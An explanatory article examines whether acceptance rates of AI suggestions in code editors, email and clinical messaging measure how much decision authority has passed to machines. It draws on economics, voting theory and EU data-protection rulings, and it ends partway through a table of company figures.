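# Acceptance rates of AI suggestions as a measure of transferred decision authority

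## What acceptance rates count and what is inferred from them

An acceptance rate is the number of an AI system's suggestions that people accept, divided by the number it shows them. A suggestion can be anything the system offers for a person to take, change or ignore, such as the rest of a half-typed line of code, a one-line answer to an email or a full draft reply to a patient. The companies that build these systems, and some of the organisations that buy them, log what happens to each suggestion. They started doing so to learn whether the suggestions were good. Regulators and researchers have since become interested in such figures as signs of how much machines now decide.

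### The life of one suggestion

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code inside a programmer's editor, is a well-documented case. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) reports counts for 2,047 developers over four weeks, with averages that cover a completion from beginning to end.

A rule in the software identifies opportunities for a completion, for instance when the cursor is not in the middle of a word. The average developer produced 13,085 such opportunities. The software drops a request if the developer types on before the model is ready, and other rules determine how much of the model's answer to display. The average developer saw 1,872 completions, about one for every seven opportunities, and accepted 504, which is 27% of the completions shown but under 4% of the opportunities. Ten minutes later, 241 of the accepted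 completions, a little under half, were still in the file unchanged, and about 140 more were there with limited changes. More of the code may have changed by the time a developer commits it, or records it in the project's history.

Email suggestions go through heavier filtering. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) described Google's system for proposing short answers on a phone. A small neural network first screened every incoming message and let about 11% through, holding back newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. A larger network then picked likely answers from a stock of vetted replies. A last step removed near-duplicates and, where the best candidates were all some form of yes, usually swapped in a no. The system offered three replies per message. Of the about 12,900 different suggestions it generated in a day, users saw 78% and used 32%. Some suggestions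 went unseen because users never opened the email or never scrolled to the bottom of it.

Hospital software passes a patient's message to a language model, which drafts a reply. Some messages, such as those with an attachment, get no draft. When there is a draft, the clinician clicks one button to start from it or another to start a blank reply. Clicking the first button counts as using the draft, however much the clinician changes it before sending.

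Each of the common measures belongs to a particular point in this sequence.

| Measure | When someone takes it | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | When the person accepts a suggestion or passes it over | Suggestions accepted divided by suggestions shown |
| Use rate (clinical studies often write "utilization") | When the person begins a reply | Replies begun from the AI draft divided by replies for which a draft was available |
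| Edit distance | When the person sends or saves the text | The number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the AI draft into the final text |
| Survival rate | At a later point, such as ten minutes on or at the commit | The part of accepted or generated AI text that is still present |
| Machine share | At the end, over the whole output | The fraction of the final output, in characters, words or lines, that the system produced |

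Acceptance rates depend on what each company counts as an acceptance or a rejection. Google counts a rejected completion only if it was visible for at least 750 milliseconds, on the reasonable assumption that people don't reject suggestions they barely had time to see. According to GitHub's current reference page, *Copilot usage metrics*, pressing the Copy button beside a block of code counts as an acceptance, but copying the same code with Ctrl+C does not.

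Machine share is the hardest of the five to define. Companies often compute it from keystrokes as programmers work, so accepted characters count even if the programmer deletes them a minute later. The result also depends on what the denominator includes besides accepted text. For the same four weeks, Google's share was 28.7% with pasted text in the denominator and 70.6% without it.

Machine share can also differ greatly from the acceptance rate. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022) reports that developers accepted 25% of single-line completions, while the model supplied 2.6% of all the code they added. The second figure is much lower because its denominator is all added code, most of which developers wrote without the model's help.

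### Headline figures from code, email and medicine

Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, reported an acceptance rate of 45% for the code completions that Google's engineers saw in March 2025. For email, Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, reported that Smart Reply accounted for about 12% of the replies people sent from phones in Inbox, a Google email app. In a five-week pilot at an American academic medical center in 2023, 162 clinicians started from the AI draft, on average, in 20% of the replies to patients where they had one.

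These rates have different denominators, so they cannot show that programmers defer to machines more than doctors do, or doctors more than people answering email. The 45% for programmers is a share of suggestions shown. The 12% for email is a share of all mobile replies, including replies to messages for which Smart Reply had offered nothing. Smart Reply shows three answers and a user can pick only one, so its acceptance rate per suggestion could not have exceeded a third even if everyone had picked one every time. The clinical 20% is a share of only those replies for which a draft existed.

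### What the figures were for

Acceptance rate caught on because it was easy to collect and buyers could use it to judge whether a coding assistant was useful. Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of the developer-analytics company DX, recalled in LeadDev's *The rise* (2025) that people at first wanted to know whether coding assistants could solve real problems at all. If developers turned the suggestions down, the tool was probably not much use. Sabrina Farmer of the software company GitLab said that a firm that pays for such a tool wants to know how many people engage with it. GitHub tells its customers in *About Copilot usage metrics* that a high rate indicates "relevant and useful" suggestions. At Google, Tabachnyk and colleagues tried to increase the amount of code the model wrote while holding the acceptance rate steady, because they took the rate as a proxy for quality and for how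 much the feature annoyed people.

Some evidence supports this reading. Ziegler and colleagues matched their logs to a survey in which developers rated their own productivity with Copilot. Acceptance rate correlated with these ratings better than any other measure they tried, including every measure of whether the code survived. The correlation was still weak, at 0.24, which accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in developers' ratings.

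A measure is valid for a purpose if we can reliably infer from it what we want to know for that purpose. The same number, even if counted correctly, can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. For example, a step counter shows roughly how far someone walked but is a poor guide to how fit they are. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), an account of a coding assistant at Meta, makes this distinction for acceptance rate. It treats the rate as a good measure of product usage but says that changes in developer productivity have to be measured separately.

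Ziegler and colleagues recommended acceptance rate for comparing small changes to the same model and warned against it when the way the tool works has changed a lot. Their example is a tool that cuts every suggestion in half and offers the two parts one after the other. Suppose a developer used to see ten suggestions and accept three, a rate of 30%. With halved suggestions, the three acceptances become six, but the seven rejections stay at seven because the developer never sees the second half of a rejected suggestion. The rate rises to six in thirteen, or 46%, although the developer has written the same program.

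*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to work out from usage logs how far a company's staff have got in adopting AI, with published thresholds for each stage. The software sorts simulated workforces into the right categories, but Young says this shows only that the stages can be computed, and that nobody has yet checked the thresholds against what happens in real companies.

### The second reading

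Data-protection law offers the clearest example of agreement rates being used as evidence about who decides, because special rules apply there to decisions that a machine takes alone. In 2019 the ICO, the United Kingdom's data-protection regulator, wrote that human reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. It also wanted companies to flag, in their internal risk reports, reviewers who always agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output. These reviewers' decisions "may effectively be classed as solely automated", according to the ICO passage quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* (2026) describes a hiring manager whose software marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications properly but only glances at the red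 ones before clicking to reject them. In the regulator's view, the software alone decided the red cases.

Similar thinking appears in work on the long-run risks of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could gradually lose control of their institutions, calls for tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. Someone who wanted that number might use an acceptance rate, since companies already have one. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) comes close to this by proposing to measure what fraction of actions in software operations AI tools initiate and how often humans override them. It predicts that real human intervention will decline where an organisation has set weak limits on its systems.

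Other work looks at refusals. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), on AI in journalism, recommends that newsrooms record when and why a journalist departs from an AI suggestion, and hypothesises that the record will be tangible evidence of professional autonomy. By that reasoning, a long run of acceptances may suggest a lack of autonomy. For AI agents, which carry out many steps in a row, the statistic is how often users let them act without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy.

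### From "accepted" to "decided by the machine"

None of these sources claims outright that a 45% acceptance rate means machines make 45% of the decisions. The ICO's version, for one, has an extra condition, that the reviewer cannot show any real assessment. But a reader who takes the rate as a direct measure of transferred decisions is relying on an argument, and it helps to have the whole of it in view:

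1. What a person accepts stays in the output.
2. What the system supplied and the person accepted, the system decided.
3. What the person typed, the person decided.
4. Accepted units matter equally.

Therefore the acceptance rate is the share of decisions transferred to the system.

Suppose a tool shows *n* suggestions and the person accepts *a* of them. At each of the *n* places, let *m* be the part of the final content that the system decided, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and let *w* be how much that place matters. The share of decisions transferred is the sum of *w* × *m* over all the places, divided by the sum of *w*. Premises 1 and 2 together set *m* to 1 wherever the person accepted, and premise 3 sets it to 0 everywhere else. Premise 4 makes the weights equal, and it must cover the refused suggestions as well as the accepted ones. The share then equals *a* divided by *n*, which is the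 acceptance rate. Even if all four premises hold, this result applies only to the places where the tool showed a suggestion, which in the Copilot data was one opening in seven.

The notation also shows whether the rate would be too high or too low if a premise were false. If premise 1 is false, the rate overstates the machine's part. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), on an assistant for writing IT automation scripts, calls the ordinary acceptance rate misleading because users can delete or heavily rewrite what they have accepted. When they do, *m* drops below 1. If premise 3 is false, the rate understates the machine's part. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a completion that contains the function the programmer was trying to remember, but with the wrong arguments.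 The programmer rejects it and types the line by hand, using that function, so the log records a rejection even though *m* is above 0. If premise 4 is false, the rate can err in either direction, depending on whether people accept the trivial suggestions or the important ones.

An acceptance rate can show the trend in the share of decisions transferred without equaling that share. If the errors stay about the same size from year to year, a rising acceptance rate still means a rising share.

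Premise 2 is a different sort of claim, because logs cannot settle it without some account of what deciding is. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* notes that this code was subject to engineers' approval. One can say that the engineers decided, because they had the right to refuse the code (formal authority), or that the decision belonged to whoever effectively controlled what the code does (real authority), who may or may not have been the engineers. Ordinary users seem to distinguish work from authority, since participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) gave distinct answers about how much work an AI should carry out and where authority over consequential decisions should remain.

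## What it means for the system to have decided

According to premise 2, the system decided whatever it supplied and the person accepted. Economists and political theorists worked on this problem long before AI suggestions existed. Managers approve what their staff propose, and voters pass budgets that officials have drawn up, but in both cases the approvals alone don't show who is in charge.

### The right to refuse and effective control

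*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. For example, shareholders have rights over a company's board but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, but they often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose.

The paper's model explains why a superior who can reject any proposal so often approves what she is given. A principal (the superior) and an agent (her subordinate) face several projects that look alike at first. At least one would be very bad for the principal, so she won't choose without knowing more. Both can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*.

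If the principal finds out, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent has proposed. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his favourite. Her own favourite would have earned her a profit of *B*, while his earns her α*B* on average, where α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests match. She approves his proposal because it is better than nothing and much safer than a blind choice. She still has the right to refuse, but she would be unwise to use it, and Aghion and Tirole say that in this situation the agent has real authority.

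The principal's expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, minus the cost of her effort. She does best to investigate until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − α*e*)*B*, which shrinks as the agent becomes better informed and as his interests come closer to hers. By the same reasoning, a sensible person checks a good AI system less than a poor one, so real authority can pass to the system as it improves, without anyone's rights changing.

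Overload has a similar effect, because it makes each investigation harder for the principal. So does lack of time. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the thesis arrives and usually have to accept it. A clinician who first thinks about a patient's question when the draft is already on her screen is in a similar position.

Aghion and Tirole don't calculate an acceptance rate, but one follows from a simple case they describe. Only two projects are worth considering, and the principal and the agent prefer the same one with probability α. The principal is informed with probability *E*. When the agent makes a proposal, an uninformed principal always accepts it and an informed principal accepts it with probability α, so the acceptance rate is 1 − *E*(1 − α). But the agent has real authority only when the principal is uninformed, which is the case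 for a share 1 − *E* of proposals.

Suppose the acceptance rate is 90%. If the principal investigates every decision and agrees with the agent 90% of the time, the agent has real authority over none of them. If she investigates half the decisions, agrees in 80% of those cases and accepts the rest unchecked, the acceptance rate is still 90%, but the agent has real authority over half the decisions. If she investigates a fifth and agrees in half of those cases, the rate is again 90%, and the agent has real authority over 80%. In this model, the share of decisions over which the agent has real authority can be anywhere from zero to the acceptance rate.

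The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model has private aims, such as a better career. A drafting system need not have any, but the argument still holds as long as its drafts sometimes differ from what a fully informed person would have chosen.

A right to refuse can also matter when the principal is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole note that if one project would harm her and the agent can prove which one, she can withhold approval until he has ruled that project out. A clinician does something similar if she accepts only drafts that quote the test result they rely on. The software would log an ordinary acceptance, even though she had set a condition for it.

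### Getting one's way and being decisive

The political philosopher Brian Barry drew a related distinction between luck and decisiveness in an article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Luck is how likely you are to get your way without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying would add to your chances. Suppose Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do. Mexico will then get its way more often, but on Barry's account this makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful.

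In Barry's equation, success is the sum of decisiveness and luck. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a study of voting rules, makes this precise. A voter is successful if the result is the one she voted for. A successful voter is also decisive if changing her vote would have changed the result. In a committee of three that decides by majority, with every combination of votes equally likely, each member is successful three quarters of the time and decisive half the time, so luck accounts for the difference of one quarter.

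If the system is the voter, an acceptance rate is a success rate in this sense, because it measures how often the person took what the system proposed. Under Premise 2, the same rate counts as a rate of decisiveness.

Voting theorists have often conflated success and decisiveness too, because a simple formula connects them when all combinations of votes are equally likely: twice the success rate equals one plus the rate of decisiveness. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only under that condition. AI suggestions don't come close to meeting it, because developers build these systems to propose what people probably want. If two voters nearly always agree, each will nearly always be successful, and their success is poor evidence that either was decisive.

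Voting theory can't settle who decided. If we treat the person and the system as two voters, the person's vote always wins, so the system is never decisive. That just restates her formal authority. The theory takes her vote as given, but a suggestion may change it.

### Influence

Influence is how much the final output would have differed had the suggestion been different or absent. For a choice between two options, A and B, we can define it as a difference between two probabilities:

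Influence = P(output A if A is suggested) − P(output A if B is suggested)

The change from having no suggestion is a separate quantity:

Change from no suggestion = P(output A if A is suggested) − P(output A if nothing is suggested)

Suppose that people choose A 70% of the time when they see no suggestion, 80% when the system suggests A and 40% when it suggests B. Influence, the difference between the rates under the two suggestions, is then 40 percentage points, while the change from no suggestion to suggesting A is only 10. The other 30 points are the drop from no suggestion to suggesting B. The two measures are equal only if suggesting B has the same effect as suggesting nothing.

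The gap between influence and the change from no suggestion can be especially large when most people already favour A. If 95% would choose A unprompted, suggesting it can add at most 5 points, but suggesting B might still lower that share by 50. The change from no suggestion can also be larger than influence. Half of people might choose A unprompted, but 70% might choose it after any draft, even a bad one arguing for B, gets them to think the matter through. Influence is then zero, because it makes no difference which option the system suggests, but the change from no suggestion is 20 points.

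A hospital that wants to know the effect of switching the drafts on needs to compare what happens with and without a suggestion. Comparing what happens under different suggestions is necessary for someone who worries about how much power the system's maker has.

Under this definition, the acceptance rate for one suggestion is not enough to calculate influence. A suggestion counts as accepted whenever the output matches it, so in a choice between A and B, anyone who does not accept B has chosen A. Influence therefore equals the acceptance rate when the system suggests A, plus the acceptance rate when it suggests B in the same kind of case, minus 100%. If both rates are 90%, influence is 80 percentage points. If people accept A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, influence is zero, because 90% choose A whatever the system suggests.

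A usage log normally contains only one of these two rates, because the system makes the suggestion it predicts will suit the case and nobody sees what would have happened with the opposite one. Experiments that vary or withhold suggestions can measure the other rate.

An invented example shows how much acceptance and influence can differ. Three clinicians, Adler, Brandt and Costa, each receive 100 drafts, each containing one decision about what the patient should do next. We specify what each clinician would have decided without the draft, though nobody would know this in real life.

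| Clinician | Drafts accepted | Accepted drafts that changed the decision | Rejected drafts that changed the decision | Decisions changed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 90 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Brandt | 90 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Costa | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Adler and Brandt have the same acceptance rate, but Adler would have made the same decision without the draft in 88 of the 90 cases where she accepted it, and Brandt in only 50. Costa rejects nearly every draft, yet the drafts often change her decisions. For example, a draft might tell a patient to stop taking a blood-pressure tablet when Costa would have kept the dose the same. She rejects the draft because she thinks stopping is wrong, but it reminds her of a side effect, so she halves the dose. The log records a rejection even though the draft changed the patient's treatment.

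Under premise 2, the system made 90 of Adler's decisions and 90 of Brandt's. Without a draft, only 2 of Adler's decisions would have been different, compared with 40 of Brandt's. Premise 3, that the person decided whatever she typed herself, is false for 30 of Costa's decisions.

These totals compare having the draft with having no draft. A comparison with a different draft could change the ranking. Perhaps Adler accepts drafts without reading them, and they happened to match what she would have written. In that case, she would have sent whatever else the system proposed for those 88 cases. Her drafts have made almost no difference to her patients so far, but whoever controls them could make a very large one. The table doesn't record whether she checks drafts before accepting them.

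### A system that predicts the person perfectly

In the extreme version of Adler's case, the system always drafts exactly what the person would have written without it. She accepts 100% of its drafts, but it has no effect on the content.

Premise 2 implies that this system decided every reply, which is hard to believe because she would have sent the same replies anyway. The system saved her some typing, but it decided nothing on any view that ties deciding to affecting the content.

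She no longer weighs each case herself, and she may get worse at it without practice. That loss of skill may matter a great deal, but it has not yet changed any decision.

A more serious worry is that she now depends on the system continuing to agree with her. In Barry's terms, she is lucky because she gets what she wants without trying. The political theorist Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, proposed that powerful people differ from lucky ones in being able to respond when someone challenges their interests. We could apply his test by replacing one draft in a hundred with something she would never have written. If she catches it, she probably had more control over the other 99 than her perfect acceptance rate suggested, but if she sends it, the agreement up to then was luck. Her acceptance rate before the replacement can't distinguish these cases because it is 100% in both.

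Lukes and Haglund think that Dowding attributes too much to luck. If outcomes repeatedly match someone's interests, they argue, chance is not a plausible explanation, and we should ask what sustains the match. For a perfect predictor, the answer may be reassuring. If the system learned from the clinician's own past replies and follows her when she changes her mind, the drafts match because her judgment shapes them, and she has a good deal of indirect control.

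But Lukes and Haglund also argue that powerful people can shape what others believe, so that those others want what suits the powerful. Something similar could happen with drafts, even if nobody intended it. After three years of reading drafts, a clinician may write similar replies without seeing one. If we withheld the draft today, she would write the same reply, and we would measure no influence because the influence came earlier. To detect it, we would have to compare her with similar clinicians who had never used the system.

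So the objection is right that zero influence today doesn't prove the person is in control. But that doesn't support premise 2, because her acceptance rate is 100% whether she trained the system, the system trained her, or the two happen to agree.

### Full acceptance of a poor outcome

The perfect predictor has no influence despite full acceptance, but in a well-known model of school budgets, full acceptance comes with a great deal of influence. In some American states, officials propose a budget for the local schools and residents vote yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, call the official who makes the proposal the agenda setter. Voters can't amend the proposal or put forward their own. If they reject it, a fallback set in advance by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

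Suppose there is only one voter, the chooser, and she cares only about how close the outcome is to her ideal. The fallback is a budget of 0, her ideal is 5 and the proposer's ideal is 10. Rejecting a proposal leaves her at 0, five units from her ideal, so she will accept anything from 0 to 10. (10 is as far from her ideal as 0, but Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes.) The proposer knows this, offers 10 and gets it. If they repeated this every year, the chooser would have an acceptance rate of 100% and an outcome no better for her than having no budget.

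The proposer's advantage depends on how bad the fallback is for the chooser. If the fallback were 3, two units below her ideal of 5, the chooser would accept nothing above 7. If it were 4, she would accept nothing above 6, and if it were 5, the proposer could not move her at all. In these cases, a well-informed proposer makes only proposals that pass, so the acceptance rate stays the same while the outcome ranges from 10 down to just above 5.

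Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them. The schools then have some money even if the vote fails, so officials can no longer threaten voters with no funding at all. In Oregon, the amount a school district could spend without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916, so the model implies that this spending still partly determined officials' bargaining power in the 1970s.

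The chooser has formal authority throughout, but the proposer has a lot of influence, since the outcome would have been 5 if he had offered 5.

Later papers examine how far this depends on having a single vote and well-informed voters. Lupia (1992) finds conditions under which any uncertainty among the voters leaves them choosing between the fallback and the setter's favourite, neither of which need be close to what any voter wants. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) let the setter make a series of proposals, each tailored to what the voters have already passed. Under conditions that hold in many settings, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, even if the voters foresee what she is doing.

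That second result concerns legislatures, where a different majority can pass each step. Someone who decides alone can keep refusing, so repeated offers can't leave her worse off than when she started, as long as she looks ahead.

A clinician with an AI draft has a better fallback than those voters, because she can write the reply herself and get exactly the text she wants, though this takes effort. If that effort is as bad for her as a text three units from her ideal of 5, she will accept any draft from 2 to 8. On a busy day the effort may be as bad as a text five units away, and she will accept anything from 0 to 10, as the chooser did. Her acceptance rate can therefore rise because she has less time, even though the drafts are no better. Good templates would lower the rate by making it easier for her to write the reply without the draft.

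The analogy no longer holds once she can edit. If the effort of turning a draft at 8 into the text she wants is as bad for her as being one unit from her ideal, she will edit it, and she will send a draft unchanged only if it is within one unit of her ideal. The model therefore suits one-tap email replies better than full drafts in a text box. An edited draft still counts as used, so a high use rate doesn't show that clinicians settled for what they were offered. Another difference is that the proposer in the budget model has little competition, while Smart Reply's three answers compete with one another.

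Romer and Rosenthal's proposer also wants the largest budget he can get. A developer who wants people to accept drafts has reason to aim for 5, where the person is happiest, rather than the limit of what she will accept. Drafts may still lean in a direction nobody chose, such as towards longer or more cautious replies. The effort of writing from scratch then determines how much of that lean people will tolerate.

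### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's highest court has ruled on a version of this problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

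The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence based on formal authority in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that where a score "plays a determining role in the granting of credit", calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. The ruling concerns SCHUFA's calculation of the score. It does not mean that banks never decide anything, or that every recommendation people usually follow is a decision.

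The judges gave two kinds of reason, one of which was about how lenders behave. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, the Court relied on the German court's account here.

The other reason was to close a gap in the law. If the score were only "a preparatory act", SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to follow those rules, but it couldn't explain the score to the customer because it generally doesn't have the information. This reason concerns who can best answer the customer's questions, and it would not apply to a code completion or a draft email.

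The finding about refusals has the same weakness as an acceptance rate. Lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores, but to work out the score's influence we would also need to know how often they would have refused the same applicants if the scores had been good. Lenders might have turned many of them down anyway, based on their own files.

But besides the refusals, the Court had the German court's statement that the score normally determines whether and how the lender contracts with the customer. The question the German court referred also concerned lenders who draw "strongly" on the score. Both are about what causes the lender's decision, not just how often the lender and the score agree. The Court set no threshold for either the score's influence or the rate of agreement.

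Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that included changes to the article's structure. An early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that talks on the final law can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

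Two Austrian cases from September 2025 show how the ruling works in practice. In one, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. According to datenschutz notizen, the Austrian data-protection authority found that the supplier had relied on a credit agency's score as a decisive criterion and that no human had taken part in the rejection. The authority therefore had no human acceptance of the score to interpret, and it applied Article 22 to the agency.

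The other case is closer to that of a clinician with a draft. Austria's public employment service has a tool that estimates jobseekers' prospects and shows advisers the result. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the country's Supreme Administrative Court sent a case about the tool back to a lower court for a fresh review (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025). Eurofound (2025), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that the lower court then found the tool lawful because the advisers kept full authority to decide.

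The trade publication PPC Land adds that the court contrasted this real authority with perfunctory oversight. Advisers had to discuss the assessment with the jobseeker, explain their reasoning and record any disagreement, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints. These safeguards give advisers occasions to reconsider and make it easier for jobseekers to object. They don't show how often advisers disagreed with the tool, or whether they would have reached a different view without it. An adviser could follow all these rules and, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, still approve whatever the tool proposed.

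## Acceptance rates of code completions

In the Copilot data from 2022, the average developer saw about 23 completions per hour of active coding and accepted six. With a suggestion every two or three minutes, developers can't think for long about each one. The software's makers also choose how it selects which suggestions to show, and those choices affect the acceptance rate as much as the programmer's judgment does.

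### From keystroke to Tab

A keystroke usually triggers an inline completion, but sending the model a request after every keystroke wouldn't be useful. Meta's assistant waits for a 20-millisecond pause before sending another request and reuses a stored answer if the request is repeated, according to *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*. Some tools also have a trigger model, a small classifier that uses clues such as typing speed to predict whether the programmer would welcome a completion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes the one at JetBrains, a company that makes code editors.

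The language model then writes a completion. It doesn't appear if the programmer has typed past it in the meantime, and a filter may also hide it, for instance because the code would not compile or because she would probably ignore it. Otherwise, it appears in grey at the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to insert it, presses Escape to dismiss it, or keeps typing.

JetBrains showed developers 31% of the completions that the model generated, and they accepted 31% of those, or about one in ten of all completions generated. Like most companies, JetBrains calculates its acceptance rate as a share of completions shown.

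### How design choices move the rate

Suppose a programmer sees 100 completions and accepts 30. Her company then installs a filter that hides the 40 she is least likely to want, including 4 that she would have accepted. She now accepts 26 of the 60 she sees, so her acceptance rate rises from 30% to 43% even though she accepts fewer completions.

Something like this may have happened at JetBrains. De Moor and colleagues compared developers with and without the filter and found that it raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% in relative terms, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. That fall was not statistically significant, and each group had only 62 to 151 developers, so the true effect could be smaller or zero.

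Filters can also use a person's history. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, trained a model on 66,329 interactions at a large technology company to predict, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. The model was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Two of the best predictors were the editor version and how often the developer had accepted suggestions before. If a company used such a model as a filter, people who usually refuse would see fewer suggestions. The company's overall acceptance rate would then rise, reaching 100% with a perfect filter, without anyone becoming more willing to accept.

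Faster suggestions can lower the acceptance rate. In one experiment at Meta, faster processing increased the number of suggestions displayed by 26% but the number accepted by only 17%. Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring*, suspect that the extra suggestions appeared at unpromising moments, such as one keystroke after the developer had rejected the previous suggestion. At Google, Tabachnyk and colleagues found a way to keep using an earlier prediction while the developer typed its first few letters. Developers saw more suggestions there too, but the acceptance rate also rose, by 17%, and the model's share of the code rose by 41%.

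Accepting a completed bracket also raises the acceptance rate as much as accepting a completed function, so the rate doesn't reflect the length of the accepted code. Dunay and colleagues report a rate of 29% for both single-line and multi-line suggestions, but multi-line ones made up only 16% of the suggestions shown and 42% of accepted characters. These figures imply that the average accepted multi-line suggestion had nearly four times as many characters as the average accepted single-line one.

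A programmer may want only part of a long suggestion. One Meta engineer complained that the first lines were often good but the suggestion then got "a bit too ambitious". The logs that Jiang and colleagues studied record whether the developer accepted a suggestion and what fraction of it they took. If a company keeps only the yes-or-no result, taking one line out of ten can count as a full acceptance.

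One intention can also produce several acceptances. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that can propose a series of related edits in a single response. Once the developer accepts the first, the editor can immediately show the next. Renaming a variable in four places might therefore add four acceptances to the log, although the developer made one decision. The same report found that developers dismissed 22% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped repeating ones they had ignored. Each repeat would have counted as another suggestion shown.

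Companies also differ on whether to count suggestions shown only briefly. Meta, like Google, excludes those shown for less than 750 milliseconds. *Diff Diffusion* (2026), which tests a faster method of predicting edits, also excludes rejections after too short a display. GitHub's 2022 study counted all completions shown. Leaving out brief displays makes the denominator smaller, which raises the rate.

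### What acceptance predicted in the Copilot study

Ziegler and colleagues sent their productivity survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview, about 12% of whom ended up in the study. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as that they completed tasks faster or felt less frustrated when using Copilot, on a five-point scale. The average of these ratings was the score for perceived productivity.

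The researchers also measured persistence, meaning whether an accepted completion was still in the file after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes. They reasoned that a completion that turns out to be wrong wastes the developer's time twice, when she reviews it and when she deletes it. Still, the acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with the productivity score, while the share of accepted completions that remained unchanged had a correlation of 0.06 after 30 seconds and none after ten minutes.

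This contrast depends partly on the denominator. If we divide the number of completions still mostly unchanged after ten minutes by the number shown instead of the number accepted, the correlation with how productive people felt is 0.22, almost as high as for acceptance. People who accept more suggestions also keep more of them. The study found that the fraction of accepted suggestions people kept was only weakly correlated with how productive they felt.

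Ziegler and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: a rough suggestion the developer can adapt may help her more than a perfect line she was about to type anyway. If so, acceptance is a reasonable sign that a suggestion was useful, even if she later rewrites it.

But a suggestion can be useful whether the programmer or the tool chose the approach. De Moor and colleagues summarise earlier research that found two main ways of working with completions. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what she wants and uses the completion to get there faster. In exploration, she relies on the tool to suggest an approach. The completion has little influence on the code in acceleration, but in exploration it may determine how the program works. She presses Tab in both cases, and either can make her feel productive. None of the twelve survey statements covered who had chosen the approach.

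Ziegler and colleagues reprint a comment from a user who was writing a function to evaluate a polynomial. Copilot filled in the code, but he wanted it to use Horner's method, so he deleted it and began again with "horner" in the function's name. Copilot then wrote that version, with one small error. The user had chosen the method, although Copilot wrote nearly all the text in the final function.

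### Figures from Google, Meta and GitHub

Google has published three acceptance rates for its internal completion tool. The middle one, 37%, comes from Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024), which also reported that completion helped to write half of all code characters. The table shows these figures alongside those of Meta, GitHub and JetBrains.

| Company and source | Acceptance rate | Suggestions counted | Machine share and its denominator |
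|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022, Google Research | 25% | Single-line, visible for over 750 ms | 2.6% of all code added |
| Google, 2024, Google Research | 37% | Inline completions | 50% of code characters |
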